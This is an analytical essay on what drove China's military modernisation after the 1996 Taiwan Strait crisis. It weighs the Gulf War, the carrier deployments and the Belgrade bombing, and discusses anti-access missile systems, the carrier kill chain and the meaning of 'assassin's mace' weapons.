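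Jiang took another eighteen months to turn these lessons into a strategy. He had never served in the PLA, where two half-brothers, General Yang Baibing and President Yang Shangkun, had great influence after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. In the autumn of 1992 Deng Xiaoping, still China's ultimate authority, removed Yang Baibing and promoted Zhang Zhen, then 78, to help Jiang command the army. In November Jiang said the PLA needed a new strategy. Zhang Wannian, the new chief of the general staff, who would later direct the exercises against Taiwan, opened a seminar on 5 December to prepare one. On 13 January 1993 Jiang presented the result to the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces.

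The new guideline told the PLA to prepare to win local wars fought with advanced technology. Jiang said that its first task, then and for a long time to come, was to prevent Taiwan from moving to independence. At the December seminar Zhang Wannian had called for a "fist" of mobile naval, air and conventional missile forces, and for a few *shashoujian*, or assassin's mace weapons, which let a weaker side disable a stronger one. Three years before the carriers arrived, China had therefore made Taiwan its main military concern and decided what kind of forces it wanted.

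The generals were less clear about whether those forces would have to fight Americans. Lai thinks Taiwan and its American patron were obviously the intended opponents. Zhang Zhen warned that future regional conflicts might involve the United States, and Washington had just sold Taiwan the F-16s. But Zhang Wannian named no enemy, and Lai was writing after China had built the anti-ship missiles he identifies with the *shashoujian* of 1992. As late as January 1996, PLA officers doubted that the United States would fight for Taiwan, so they can hardly have treated American intervention as a firm planning assumption.

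In *Active Defense*, MIT political scientist Taylor Fravel gives the Gulf War most of the credit. Chinese military leaders watched the war on television and recognised a new era of precision air warfare, according to MIT's article on the book, *The (evolving) art of war*. Fravel argues that China changes its strategy when warfare changes significantly and the party leadership is united enough to let senior officers respond. He counts three major changes in strategy since 1949, in 1956, 1980 and 1993.

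The dates in Lai's account fit Fravel's theory well, since the lesson came in 1991 and the strategy followed only after Deng had settled the quarrel over the army. Jiang's speech also supports Fravel over the view that a growing threat explains the change, because Jiang told the commission that China's regional security environment had never been better. Lai, however, calls the speech gloomy in tone and stresses its passages on Taiwan. He adds that Jiang needed a strategy of his own to consolidate his power. Fravel's theory explains why the PLA wanted to fight in a new way, but Lai better explains why it expected to do so near Taiwan.

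China kept its 1993 strategic guideline after the American carrier deployments and the Belgrade bombing, and revised it only in 2004. If the crisis had started the buildup, China would probably have adopted a new strategy soon afterward.

### What China bought from Russia, and when

China's purchases of Russian weapons also began before the crisis. The United States had been helping to improve the electronics of the J-8 II, China's best fighter, but suspended the programme after the Tiananmen crackdown in 1989. Moscow, China's enemy since the late 1960s, was by then willing to sell its latest aircraft. Liu Huaqing, who oversaw the PLA's equipment, sent a delegation to explore the offer. Lai dates the purchase of the Su-27 fighter, along with other Soviet weapons, to 1992.

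China's first orders for Russian S-300 long-range air defence missiles and quiet Kilo diesel-electric submarines also came too early to be a response to the carriers. Published accounts give different contract dates, but the first S-300s reached China in 1993 and the first Kilo in early 1995. China later bought more of both, including eight Kilos ordered in 2002. The crisis may have affected the size of those later orders, but so may the 1999 US bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade.

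China's purchase of *Sovremenny*-class destroyers, large Russian ships armed with the supersonic Sunburn anti-ship missile, best fits the usual account. According to Ross, China began negotiating for them in 1996, after the confrontation, and one of their important missions was to make Washington hesitate before intervening in the strait again. But the navy already had other reasons to want large destroyers, so the crisis may only have decided which ships China bought and when. Liu Huaqing had regarded guided-missile destroyers as the navy's main surface ships of the future since the mid-1960s. In 1975 he proposed a balanced ocean-going fleet, with an aircraft carrier in service by 1990, to protect China's growing trade.

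The crisis only partly explains the short-range missiles opposite Taiwan. The DF-15 was already in service when the PLA fired it in July 1995, and Zhang Wannian had asked for conventional missile forces in 1992. After the crisis, China placed more of the missiles in Fujian. Ross connects this, and China's cruise missile programme, to the belief that missiles might be the only weapon able to deter Taiwanese independence, because they were the only Chinese conventional weapons that American forces could not defeat. The American carriers contributed to that belief, since the PLA would have worried less about American defences if it had expected the Americans to stay away. But the PLA could also have wanted more missiles because the first six had worked, frightening investors in Taiwan in 1995 before any American ship had moved.

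Ross allows that China's modernisation programme "might have led to such deployments anyway", but argues that their pace, quantity and quality changed because the PLA now expected to have to fight the Americans. The purchases support him on the destroyers and are at least consistent with his view of the missiles. They do not support the idea that China turned to Russia for weapons because of the carriers.

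### The Belgrade bombing and the 995 Project

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in the Kosovo War, an American B-2 stealth bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The US government blamed outdated target data. Most Chinese did not believe this, and the bombing set off protests across the country.

Henley (2021), in *PLA Operational Concepts and Centers of Gravity in a Taiwan Conflict*, dates the start of the PLA's planning "in earnest" for a war with the United States over Taiwan to the embassy bombing. Henley, who had retired from the US Department of Defense, was testifying to a congressional commission on China. He argues that the whole Kosovo war alarmed Beijing because an American-led coalition had attacked a sovereign state without United Nations approval and separated a province from it, and Chinese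 leaders could easily imagine the same happening with Taiwan. The embassy bombing then seemed to show hostility towards China in particular, and made a war over the island suddenly look close.

Henley says that one immediate result of the bombing was a sharp acceleration in weapons modernisation under the 995 Program, more often called the 995 Project. The defence trade magazine ADBR reports that China-watchers believe the Central Military Commission set up the project shortly after the bombing and named it after the date, the fifth month of 1999. Chinese official sources have said little about it, although a 2015 headline in the party-run newspaper *Global Times* credited the "secretive" project with a sudden surge in new weapons. The evidence that the project existed and followed the bombing is fairly good, but it is much harder to tell which weapons it started and which it only paid for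 sooner.

The US Department of Defense (2000) reported to Congress that some Chinese officials had seriously considered raising the priority of defence in national development. Since Deng's time, defence had come fourth among China's "four modernisations", after agriculture, industry, and science and technology. Jiang's 1993 guideline kept that order by making military modernisation subject to economic growth. The debate suggests that the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade led officials to question this order, which the 1996 carrier deployments had not done.

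Retired PLA officers remember the bombing in much the same way, though they were speaking on its 25th anniversary, when Chinese leaders were promising never to forget the humiliation. In the South China Morning Post's *How the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing by US was a 'wake-up' call* (2024), former colonel Yue Gang says that the Gulf War had shocked the leadership into trying to modernise the army, but that a lack of money held the effort back until the bombing "greatly accelerated the reforms". The PLA was especially struck that the bombs had gone through several floors of the building, and it set out to master precision-guided weapons and rebuild its air defences.

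Even without the embassy bombing, the war in Kosovo would have influenced the PLA. A South China Morning Post report from the time, *Nato's war speeds PLA's pace of change*, describes PLA command centres and think tanks analysing the air campaign in detail before the embassy was hit. Observers already expected the PLA to devote unprecedented resources to high-technology warfare. Some of the reforms often credited to the bombing were also under way before it. To carry out the 1993 strategy, China created a General Armaments Department in 1998 to improve the design and purchase of weapons, and the Central Military Commission issued new rules for joint operations by the army, navy and air force in January 1999.

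Henley's date conflicts with the one Gunness and Saunders favour. They write that the carrier deployment convinced Chinese leaders that they had to plan for American intervention in any future war over Taiwan, and that PLA leaders began to do so. Ross says much the same, but his interviews ran until 2000, and one of the Chinese articles he cites, by Ye Zicheng, came out in October 1999, five months after the bombing. By then Chinese scholars had both the carriers and the bombing as reasons to expect the Americans to fight, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two in Ross's evidence.

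Still, Ross and Henley may be describing different stages. After March 1996 the PLA could have assumed that the United States would intervene while still thinking a war unlikely for many years. The embassy bombing in Belgrade made war seem near and led the PLA to act on that assumption through studies and field exercises. Henley describes a series of these in the early 2000s, from which the PLA appears to have learned that an invasion would be far harder to prepare than it had thought.

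### When spending rose

China's published defence budget rose by more than 10 per cent in every year from 1991 to 2005. The Global Taiwan Institute correctly reports double-digit increases but gives the wrong starting date. The budget grew from about 29 billion yuan in 1990 to 64 billion in 1995, 121 billion in 2000 and 247 billion in 2005. The increases in 1996 and 1997 were each about 13 per cent, smaller than the 1995 increase, which the government had set before Lee Teng-hui went to Cornell.

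Between 1992 and 1995 China's military budget grew by nearly 70 per cent, but consumer prices rose by about two thirds, so the PLA could buy hardly more in 1995 than in 1992. Adjusted for consumer prices, the budget then grew by roughly 4 per cent in 1996, 10 per cent in 1997, 16 per cent in 1998 and 17 per cent in 1999.

The defence budget began to grow faster in real terms in 1997. This is the best evidence in the budget for the usual account, since the 1997 budget was the first the leadership drew up after the United States sent the carriers. But the main reason for the faster growth was that inflation fell from 17 per cent in 1995 to 3 per cent in 1997, and prices then declined for two years. The government could have reduced the budget increases as prices steadied, and it did not. The crisis may have been one reason for that choice. Another was that in 1998 Jiang ordered the PLA to give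 up its commercial businesses, and the government had to make up for some of the lost income.

Gunness and Saunders write that Chinese leaders increased military budgets after the carrier deployment to pay for modernisation. The figures are consistent with this but support it only modestly. Yue, who wanted more money for the army, remembers 1997 as a low point, when the budget was only 1.03 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) and modernisation was "hard to move forward". The leadership had not yet given the army a larger share of national income.

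The case for 1999 as the turning point is also weaker than it first appears. Double-digit increases in the defence budget began before then, although the South China Morning Post dates more than a decade of them from that year. The increase in 2000, the first budget after the Belgrade embassy bombing, was only about 12 per cent, followed by 19 per cent in 2001 and 18 per cent in 2002. This timing fits with the leadership deciding in 1999 to modernise faster and paying for it in the next five-year plan, which began in 2001.

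By 2005 the official military budget was still only about 1.3 per cent of GDP. The economy had doubled in size since 1997, and most of the extra money came from that growth. Even without any shock, China's military would have had much more money if the country had spent the same modest share of its income throughout.

The official budget in these years also excluded purchases of foreign weapons, which is partly why outside estimates, such as those of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), are higher. The budget curve therefore does not show when China decided to buy the *Sovremenny* destroyers, the purchase most closely tied to the crisis.

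### What 1996 can explain

*How China's Defense Innovation System Is Advancing the Country's Military Technological Rise* (Cheung 2018) treats all three shocks as successive increases in the threat that Chinese leaders perceived, each of which put more pressure on the arms industry. Tai Ming Cheung, who studies China's defence industry at the University of California, San Diego, argues that without such outside pressure and the support of top leaders, the industry would very likely have remained stuck. Its large state-owned firms had resisted innovation from the 1950s to the end of the 1990s.

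Cheung adds that pressure has little effect without money, plans and access to foreign technology. This helps explain why the greatest of the military lessons, in 1991, produced relatively few weapons at first. China had little money then, and its arms industry was in poor condition. By 1999 it had low inflation, a growing economy, several years of experience in buying Russian weapons and an arms industry that the government had begun to reform. A similar shock could then have a much larger effect, so the burst of activity after Belgrade does not prove that Belgrade mattered most.

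The three shocks also influenced different decisions. The Gulf War and the politics of 1992 gave the PLA its strategy, and the arms trade with Russia began in the same period. The carriers most clearly affected the PLA's choice of opponent. A PLA preparing only for Taiwan's forces would still have wanted better aircraft and missiles, but would have had much less need for ways to hit American ships and bases. The Belgrade embassy bombing made the buildup more urgent and probably increased its funding.

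Even without the carriers, the PLA probably would have started planning to face US forces after Kosovo. If so, the deployment brought the change forward by about three years. But the carriers may have affected how Chinese leaders understood Kosovo. They saw a war over a Yugoslav province as a rehearsal for a war over Taiwan, and they had already watched the US Navy come to Taiwan's aid once. If the ships had stayed away in 1996, the bombing in Belgrade might still have outraged them but seemed less relevant to Taiwan.

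The crisis did not give China its strategy or begin its arms purchases, and at most it contributed to the rise in spending, so it is too strong to say that it caused the buildup. A narrower claim, that the carriers turned an existing modernisation programme towards preparing for a war with the United States, has good support from Ross, from Gunness and Saunders, and from the change in what PLA officers said. This claim still depends mostly on interviews and later recollections. Minutes of the Central Military Commission from 1996 and 1999, or the internal justification for the destroyer purchase, could confirm or overturn it.

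The buildup also continued after the alarm faded. By 2004 the United States was occupied with the wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and seemed less eager to support Taiwanese independence. Henley reports that in September of that year Hu Jintao, Jiang's successor, told a national conference on Taiwan to "struggle to negotiate, prepare to fight, [but] don't be afraid to wait". The PLA went back to preparing for a war in the distant future.

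## The system China built to keep carriers away

To fight the United States over Taiwan, the PLA first had to find American ships. According to Ross, it could not locate the *Independence* in March 1996. Chinese photographic satellites dropped their film to Earth in capsules, so their pictures showed where a ship had been days earlier. The PLA had no early-warning aircraft in service, and its ordinary coastal radars could detect ships only as far as the horizon, a few dozen kilometres out. The DF-15 flew to a fixed point and could not adjust to a moving target. China's anti-ship missiles could, but their range was only about 100 kilometres, so the ship or aircraft launching them would first have had to get past the carrier's fighters.

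Americans call the forces that China built to change this anti-access/area denial, or A2/AD. Anti-access forces keep an outside power from entering a region, and area-denial forces stop it from operating freely within it. Chinese and American analysts also use the term counter-intervention. The Strategy Bridge's *Defeating Anti-Access/Area Denial in the West Pacific* describes the main parts: long-range ballistic and cruise missiles with sensors to aim them, air defences and fighters to protect the missiles, and submarines and missile-armed ships as a further threat. These forces are useful to China even if it does not control the open ocean, as long as they make the ocean too dangerous for an outside power. The political scientist Stephen Biddle calls such strategies "very common historically" in the interview *Stephen Biddle on Strategy in the Western Pacific* (Merighi 2017).

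Analysts use two lines of islands to mark distances in the region. The first island chain runs from Japan through Taiwan and the Philippines towards the Malay Peninsula, and the second runs from Japan through Guam, an American territory with large air and naval bases. In 1996 the *Independence* operated just beyond the first chain.

### The kill chain

A kill chain is the sequence of steps from detecting a target to hitting it and assessing the result, and it fails if any step fails. An attack on a carrier has six steps: detecting the ship in a wide area, tracking it, passing its position to a launch unit, launching the missile, guiding the missile in the last part of its flight, and finding out what it hit.

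The PLA's long-range detection system includes skywave over-the-horizon radars on the mainland, which bounce radio waves off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. In its latest annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the US Department of Defense judges that these radars can probably detect ships and aircraft between the two island chains. They give only a rough position, so other sensors have to locate the target more precisely.

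Satellites do most of that work. The Tribune's *China poses a serious threat to American space dominance* (2026) reports that a US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) study of space threats, published in late October 2026, counted more than 510 Chinese satellites for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Many are nominally civil or commercial, like the Jilin-1 imaging satellites, but the PLA can use their data. Some reconnaissance satellites take photographs, some carry radar, which works at night and through cloud, and others detect the radio and radar signals that ships send out. The Yaogan series, which China has launched since 2006, includes all three types. El Español's *La inteligencia militar de EEUU alerta del plan de China* (2026) reports that better sensors of each type have made it easier to watch carriers.

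The satellite count is imprecise. The Pentagon's 2025 report gives more than 359 satellites for January 2024 in one passage and more than 500 for the end of that year in another, although it counts only 67 launched during the year. The two passages probably use different definitions. Both agencies say that the fleet has more than tripled since 2018.

Tracking a carrier is harder than detecting it because the ship keeps moving and has to be observed repeatedly. According to DIA findings reported in The Vanguard USA's *DIA says China could field orbital directed-energy weapons* (2026), China's low-orbit satellites need at most half an hour to get a picture of any place in the world. The DIA also found that Ludi Tance-4, a radar satellite in geosynchronous orbit since 2023, covers much of the Indo-Pacific continuously. A satellite in that orbit keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and so stays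 over the same region, but from about 36,000 kilometres up it captures less detail. At closer range, the PLA can use early-warning aircraft, drones and warships that shadow the carrier. Submarines can recognise a carrier by its sound, but a diesel submarine is too slow to follow one and has to come near the surface and transmit to report what it has heard, which may reveal its position.

Fibre-optic cables on the mainland and communications satellites then carry the position to the launch units. The Pentagon thinks this network of sensors and communications largely determines the PLA's reach. In April 2024 China dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had been responsible for both space and networks, and divided its work between separate forces under the Central Military Commission. A sighting from space may now have to pass through several organisations and still reach a missile crew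 within minutes.

The best-known weapons in this system are the DF-21D and the DF-26B, anti-ship versions of two truck-launched ballistic missiles. H-6 bombers, surface ships and submarines can fire other anti-ship missiles. A ballistic missile leaves the atmosphere and comes back down at many times the speed of sound, which gives the ship's defences little time to respond. To hit a ship, its warhead needs a sensor, called a seeker, to find the target and a way to steer towards it. VietNamNet's *Tên lửa DF-26B Trung Quốc có sức mạnh khủng cỡ nào* puts the error of the basic DF-26 at a few hundred metres. That may be accurate enough for an air base, but a missile with that error would often miss a carrier, which is about 330 metres long, so the anti-ship version depends on its seeker.

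Assessment gets the least attention of the six steps. Before the PLA fires again, it has to know whether it hit the carrier, an escort, a decoy or nothing. To find out, it must detect and track the group again, after the Americans have learned that they are under attack.

### What a delay of minutes does

Ten minutes after a satellite photographs a carrier sailing at 30 knots, the ship may be about 9 kilometres away, and after 30 minutes about 28. The PLA does not know which way the ship has turned, so it could be anywhere in a circle of that radius. The circle covers about 270 square kilometres after 10 minutes and about 2,400, nine times as much, after 30.

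The ship can keep moving from the moment a sensor sees it until the missile's own seeker finds it. In that time, someone has to process the image, confirm that the ship is a carrier, get permission to fire and launch. A ballistic missile then takes another ten to twenty minutes to fly these distances. If all this takes an hour, the circle the ship could be in has grown to about 9,700 square kilometres. For a subsonic cruise missile, which needs about two hours to fly 1,800 kilometres, it is nearly 39,000. An image every half hour is therefore not enough by itself, and the missile needs newer information during its flight. According to the missile-tracking project of the Washington think tank CSIS, Chinese experts claimed in 2019 that the DF-26 gets such updates, possibly from ground and naval radars as well as its own.

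Suppose that each of the five steps up to the hit works 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. The whole chain then works 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33 of the time, or about one attempt in three. At 90 percent each, it works 59 percent of the time. If jamming cuts one step from 80 to 20 percent and the other four stay at 80, the chain works 8 percent of the time.

Every missile in a salvo relies on the same detection, tracking and message, which together succeed only 51 percent of the time in this example. Firing more missiles at once can make up for failures in launching and guidance, but it cannot raise the overall chance of success above 51 percent. To do better, the PLA would have to start again with a new search. Three separate attempts would succeed at least once about 70 percent of the time.

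The 80 percent figure is only an illustration, and real failures would not be independent, since one jammer or storm could disrupt several steps. But the example helps explain how the system could matter without being reliable. One chance in three is too low for a Chinese general to build a war plan on, but it would still alarm an American president deciding whether to send a ship with some 5,000 people on board. Clinton faced no comparable risk when he sent carriers in 1996.

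### Airfields and ports

Because an airfield does not move, the PLA can measure its position years in advance. It then doesn't need to detect or track the target, and the message to the launch unit is simple. In the same example, if launch and guidance each succeed 80 percent of the time, both succeed 64 percent of the time, and here a larger salvo does help.

The United States has few large bases near Taiwan. Kadena Air Base, on the Japanese island of Okinawa, is about 600 kilometres away and within range of several types of Chinese missile. Guam is about 3,000 kilometres from the mainland, within range of the DF-26. Missiles can crater the runways and destroy fuel stores and parked aircraft. Ports are vulnerable too, including Yokosuka in Japan, where the US Navy keeps a carrier. American warships normally reload their large defensive missiles in port, so damage to the harbours would also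 weaken the fleet's defences at sea.

The threats to carriers and bases add to each other because both would force aircraft to fly farther. In March 1996 the *Independence* was about 400 kilometres from the likely fighting. A jet cruising at 900 kilometres an hour makes that round trip in about 53 minutes. From 2,000 kilometres the round trip takes nearly four and a half hours. If each aircraft stays over the strait for 90 minutes, keeping one there around the clock requires an average of about 1.6 aircraft in the air from 400 kilometres and about four from 2,000. A carrier with the same number of aircraft and pilots can therefore keep far fewer of them over Taiwan from the longer distance.

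The longer flight also requires refuelling in the air, because a carrier's fighters can go little more than 1,000 kilometres and return on their own fuel. Most of the large tanker aircraft fly from the bases that the missiles threaten. The Pentagon's report also lists China's PL-17, a long-range air-to-air missile for use against "high-value" aircraft, the usual term for tankers and radar planes. The J-16 fighter carries it, and the two together reach about 1,400 kilometres. China could therefore reduce American air power over Taiwan without hitting a carrier.

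### The missile force in numbers

The Pentagon thinks Chinese strikes would probably be effective out to 1,500–2,000 nautical miles (about 2,800–3,700 kilometres) from the mainland, and could seriously challenge American involvement if China had them in sufficient volume. The ranges below come from its 2025 report. The numbers of ballistic missiles and launchers come from *New Pentagon maps show the reach of China's expanding missile force*, a news article on that report, except for the short-range total. That total and the cruise missile figure come from DIA estimates in The Washington Times (2026).

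| Weapon | Range (km) | Listed targets | Missiles in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-11A, DF-15, DF-16 (short-range ballistic) | 300–1,000 | Land | 900 |
| DF-17, DF-21 (medium-range ballistic) | 1,500–2,000 | Land, ships | 1,300 on 300 launchers |
| CJ-10, CJ-100 (ground-launched cruise) | 1,500–2,000 | Land, ships | 300 |
| DF-26 (intermediate-range ballistic) | 3,000–4,000 | Land, ships | 550 on 300 launchers |
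| DF-27 (intercontinental ballistic) | 5,000–8,000 | Land, ships | – |
| H-6 bomber with YJ-12 or YJ-83 missiles | 3,100–4,000, including the bomber's flight | Ships | – |

The DF-15, which China fired in 1995–96, is now among the shortest-ranged missiles on the list. The totals include versions built for land targets and versions with nuclear warheads, so they do not show how many missiles could attack a carrier. In a war, China could use the DF-26 against Guam as well as ships, or arm it with a nuclear warhead, but it has fewer than two of these missiles for each launcher and could run out in a long campaign.

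Growth has also been uneven. Intermediate-range missiles rose from 500 to 550 in a year, and their launchers from 250 to 300. Medium-range missiles stayed at 1,300, while ground-launched cruise missiles fell from 400 to 300.

The DF-27 is the most important addition. The Pentagon lists it among the conventional weapons that China has fielded, with an anti-ship role and enough range to reach ships near Hawaii. Erickson (2025), *The Pentagon's New China Report*, a commentary by a US Naval War College specialist, mentions these "conventional" intercontinental missiles in its headline. China is also deploying anti-ship missiles more widely at sea. The YJ-20 is hypersonic, flying at more than five times the speed of sound, and Wei (2026), *PLA showcases YJ-20 hypersonic missiles as Balikatan drills heat up*, puts its range at 1,000–1,500 kilometres. China first put it on its largest surface warships.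 Hiru News' *Chinese state media showcase wider deployment of closely watched anti-ship missile* (2026) reported that state television showed a launch from a Type 052D destroyer in July 2026. China has about 40 of these destroyers, which can carry the missiles hundreds of kilometres out to sea before launch.

The 2025 report is shorter than earlier editions because the Pentagon now concentrates on new information and no longer repeats its older assessments, according to Korda (2026) in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*. If the report omits a weapon or a weakness, that does not mean the Pentagon has changed its mind about it.

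### What China has tested

In January 2019 Chinese state television showed a launch of the DF-26, and *Global Times* said the missile could hit a moving carrier. Janes, the British defence publisher, noted that some Western analysts were sceptical because they had seen no evidence of a test against a moving target at sea.

China has since claimed such a test, at least unofficially. In August 2020 the PLA fired missiles into the South China Sea, and the US military confirmed the launches. Wang Xiangsui, a retired senior colonel, later said that a DF-26B from Qinghai, in the north-west, and a DF-21D from Zhejiang, on the east coast, had hit a moving ship near the Paracel Islands. The South China Morning Post's *China’s ‘aircraft-carrier killer’ missiles successfully hit target ship in South China Sea* called this the first Chinese disclosure of details. If Wang's account is true, the PLA has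 completed every step of the chain at least once. But he described the launches as a warning to the United States, which gave him a reason to present them as a success. The PLA also knew where its own target ship was, so the test is weak evidence that it could find an American one.

Later evidence comes mostly from state television. In June 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese official media showcases DF-17 hypersonic missile launch for first time* (2026), missile units trained in the Gobi Desert under strong electromagnetic interference, and newer systems had greatly shortened launch preparation time. Footage from July showed a DF-26 with a flattened nose, which *Chinese footage reveals previously unseen DF-26 variant* (Rahmat, 2026) links to a possible anti-ship role. Around the start of November, another broadcast showed a DF-26B hitting a model carrier in the Taklamakan Desert. VietNamNet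 reports that some analysts think the film may be old, and that some targets at the range sit on rails to imitate movement. Such a range can test the seeker and the warhead, but not the search for a ship across an ocean or an attack on a target that shoots back, jams and turns.

The Pentagon writes that the PLA's leaders are keenly aware that China's forces have not fought for decades and have never fought with their present weapons or organisation. Beijing removed its defence minister, Li Shangfu, in October 2023, probably over corruption in the weapons-buying department he used to run. Corrupt purchasing could mean that some equipment is worse than its specifications, though nobody outside the PLA knows how much.

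### How far the system would work in a war

Much of the scholarly argument concerns distance. The curve of the Earth blocks radar, so an aircraft at 10,000 metres can detect a large ship only out to a little over 400 kilometres. To look farther, the aircraft has to fly away from its own air defences and towards the enemy's fighters. *Future Warfare in the Western Pacific* (Biddle and Oelrich, 2016) starts from physical limits of this kind. Missile launchers can hide among hills and buildings, while ships stand out against empty sea, so a country with good missiles and sensors can defend itself well close to its own coast but less well farther away. America's allies can use the same advantage against Chinese ships.

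Biddle and Oelrich therefore call the threat real but geographically limited. They expect the United States to lose its present freedom to operate everywhere in the western Pacific, but they do not expect China to gain control in its place. Each side would dominate the area around its own or its allies' land, and neither could move ships or aircraft safely across much of the East and South China Seas.

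The Diplomat's *Don't Be Too Sure About a Stalemated US-China Military Balance* (2016) objected that the earlier analysis focused on a campaign to dominate a particular piece of land. China might instead try to destroy American ships wherever it could, because warships take years to build and the United States has few shipyards that could replace them. In that case, even a weapon that seldom works at long range could be worth firing. The debate continued in *How Good Are China's Antiaccess/Area-Denial Capabilities* (Erickson, Montgomery and colleagues, 2017).

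The growth of China's satellite fleet since 2016 has weakened the argument from distance. Satellites can detect targets over the horizon, and Ludi Tance-4 did not exist when Biddle and Oelrich wrote. The DF-27 has also made missile range much less of a limit. But these satellite figures are for peacetime. In a war, the United States would try to blind or jam China's satellites, as China would try to do to American ones, and the PLA might lose much of its long-range surveillance in the first days.

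A carrier group can also break the chain with its own defenses. Under emission control, it turns off its radars and radios so that satellites that track such signals have none to detect. Radar satellites can still detect the ship. With its own radars off, the ship also loses much of its ability to spot incoming missiles, so it needs aircraft or other ships to watch for them. Decoys can draw off a missile's seeker, jammers can confuse it, and changing course after a satellite passes makes the satellite's last image less useful. The escorts can try to shoot down any missiles that still arrive. Each measure needs to defeat only one step. In the earlier example, badly degrading one step cut the chance of a hit from one in three to one in twelve.

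However, a carrier group under repeated attack would run out of interceptors and have to leave to reload, and the United States may not have enough missiles to replace them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026), which calls for a two-year programme of weapons production, argues that the American arsenal is now too depleted to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. That claim covers the whole arsenal rather than ship defences in particular. If interceptors are also depleted, China could overcome a good defence by continuing to fire.

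The sceptics' best argument, distance, is weakest for Taiwan. According to a Harvard Belfer Center policy brief on the article, with sound policies Chinese A2/AD need not become a decisive long-term threat to Japan, South Korea, the Philippines or the Spratly Islands. The list omits Taiwan, which is less than 200 kilometres from the mainland across most of the strait. Chinese aircraft and coastal missiles can therefore cover the island and the water around it without long-range satellites or the DF-26. The 1996 position of the *Independence* is within the range at which even a limited version of the system should work best.

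## Assassin's mace weapons and the search for pressure short of nuclear threats

Chinese officers began searching for *shashoujian*, or assassin's mace weapons, in the early 1990s, and missiles that can hit a carrier were one result. American analysts have argued for more than twenty years over whether the word refers to a secret weapons programme or is only a figure of speech. The answer matters to the usual account of the crisis because Chinese officers were already using the word before the American carriers arrived.

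### From a hidden club to a trump card

The word *shashoujian* joins the Chinese characters for "kill", "hand" and a type of club. Jason Bruzdzinski's *Demystifying Shashoujian* (2004) describes the hand mace as a rod 15 to 20 inches long that a fighter could hide in a wide sleeve and use to break a sword or crush a helmeted skull. A Taiwanese source he cites traces the word to a legend about a Tang dynasty general who taught his cousin to fight with the weapon but kept his best stroke, the *shashoujian*, to himself. The word can therefore mean a technique as well as a weapon, and Chinese officers use it for both.

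In modern Chinese, "assassin's mace" is an everyday expression for a trump card. Wired reported in 2009, in a passage quoted on Wikipedia, that sports commentators, businessmen and even romantic advice columnists used it.

Bruzdzinski dates the noticeable use of *shashoujian* ("assassin's mace") in defence writing to 1995. He relies heavily on Michael Pillsbury, a former Pentagon official who translated more than 20 Chinese articles containing the word. By 1997 General Liu Jingsong, head of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, was linking *shashoujian* to the old Chinese idea that an inferior force can defeat a superior one, and writing in a restricted journal about how to attack an American carrier with such weapons. In August 1998 the defence minister, Chi Haotian, said that creating "some shashoujian" was among the tasks Jiang Zemin had set for the armed forces.

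Harvard's Alastair Iain Johnston disputed this chronology. In a 2002 paper he counted how often the word appeared and found almost no military or political use before 1999, although economic writers had used it widely. Both men could be right, since twenty-odd articles over several years would hardly show up in a count of everything Chinese officers and officials published. But if Lai's account of the December 1992 strategy seminar is correct, military use began before either date, because Zhang Wannian asked for a few *shashoujian* there. Senior officers probably used the word first in closed meetings, then in specialist journals, and in public speeches only in the late 1990s.

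### Secret programme, sea denial or figure of speech

Pillsbury believes that the Chinese government uses the term "Assassin's Mace" for a new class of weapons meant to defeat a superior opponent. In Real Clear Defense's *China’s 7 Fears When it Comes to America*, he calls the Assassin's Mace a key part of China's effort to counter the American threat. He also reports that when he asked a senior PLA strategist about the term, the strategist said he could not discuss it.

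Jiang's own statements are better evidence. In May 1999, after the Belgrade embassy bombing, he told the PLA leadership to master a new *shashoujian* "as quickly as possible", and he repeated the call in August. A year later, according to reports of a secret memo, he rejected the PLA's requests for large budget increases and ordered it to develop *shashoujian* instead. In November 2000, a Hong Kong newspaper reported that he wanted these weapons for a struggle over Taiwan in which the United States might intervene.

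Reports also surfaced in 2000 claiming that party leaders, meeting at the resort of Beidaihe in August 1999, had approved a secret weapons programme with the code number 998. The number seems to combine the year and the month, as in the 995 Project. The two may have been separate programmes, or one programme leaked under two names.

Pillsbury thought that a February 2001 article in the PLA's newspaper confirmed the plan. But the passage that Bruzdzinski reproduces only quotes Jiang calling for new *shashoujian* to protect China's sovereignty and security. The quotation is so close to Jiang's August 1999 speech that it is probably the same sentence in a different translation. A June 2002 newspaper article is stronger evidence. It reported that the Central Military Commission had approved "several projects for shashoujian weapons" and that missile units had already received some. Bruzdzinski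 concludes that nobody can prove or rule out a secret programme from such material.

Pillsbury's later book, *The Hundred-Year Marathon*, left the matter in dispute. A hostile review, China Focus' *A Secret Plot by an Ancient Civilization to Take Over the World*, cites the book's Assassin's Mace passage as an example of claims that rest on private conversations and that readers cannot check.

Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, uses "assassin's mace" more narrowly in *The Long Game* (2021), to mean mines, missiles and submarines. He argues that the Tiananmen crackdown, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse persuaded Chinese leaders that the United States was their main threat. They responded by quietly weakening Washington's means of controlling China's behaviour, a strategy Doshi calls blunting. At sea, they put off the goal of controlling distant waters, which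 would have required carriers, and concentrated on denying nearby waters to the US Navy with these cheaper weapons.

China's early purchase of Kilo submarines and its long delay in acquiring an aircraft carrier fit this argument. Chinese writers also had American carriers in mind. In 2002 one listed aircraft, submarines, anti-ship missiles, torpedoes and mines as the carrier's "five major killers", and noted that mines had damaged two American warships in the Gulf War. But PLA authors used the word *shashoujian* for sea-denial weapons and also for unrelated capabilities, including information warfare and China's own nuclear missile submarines.

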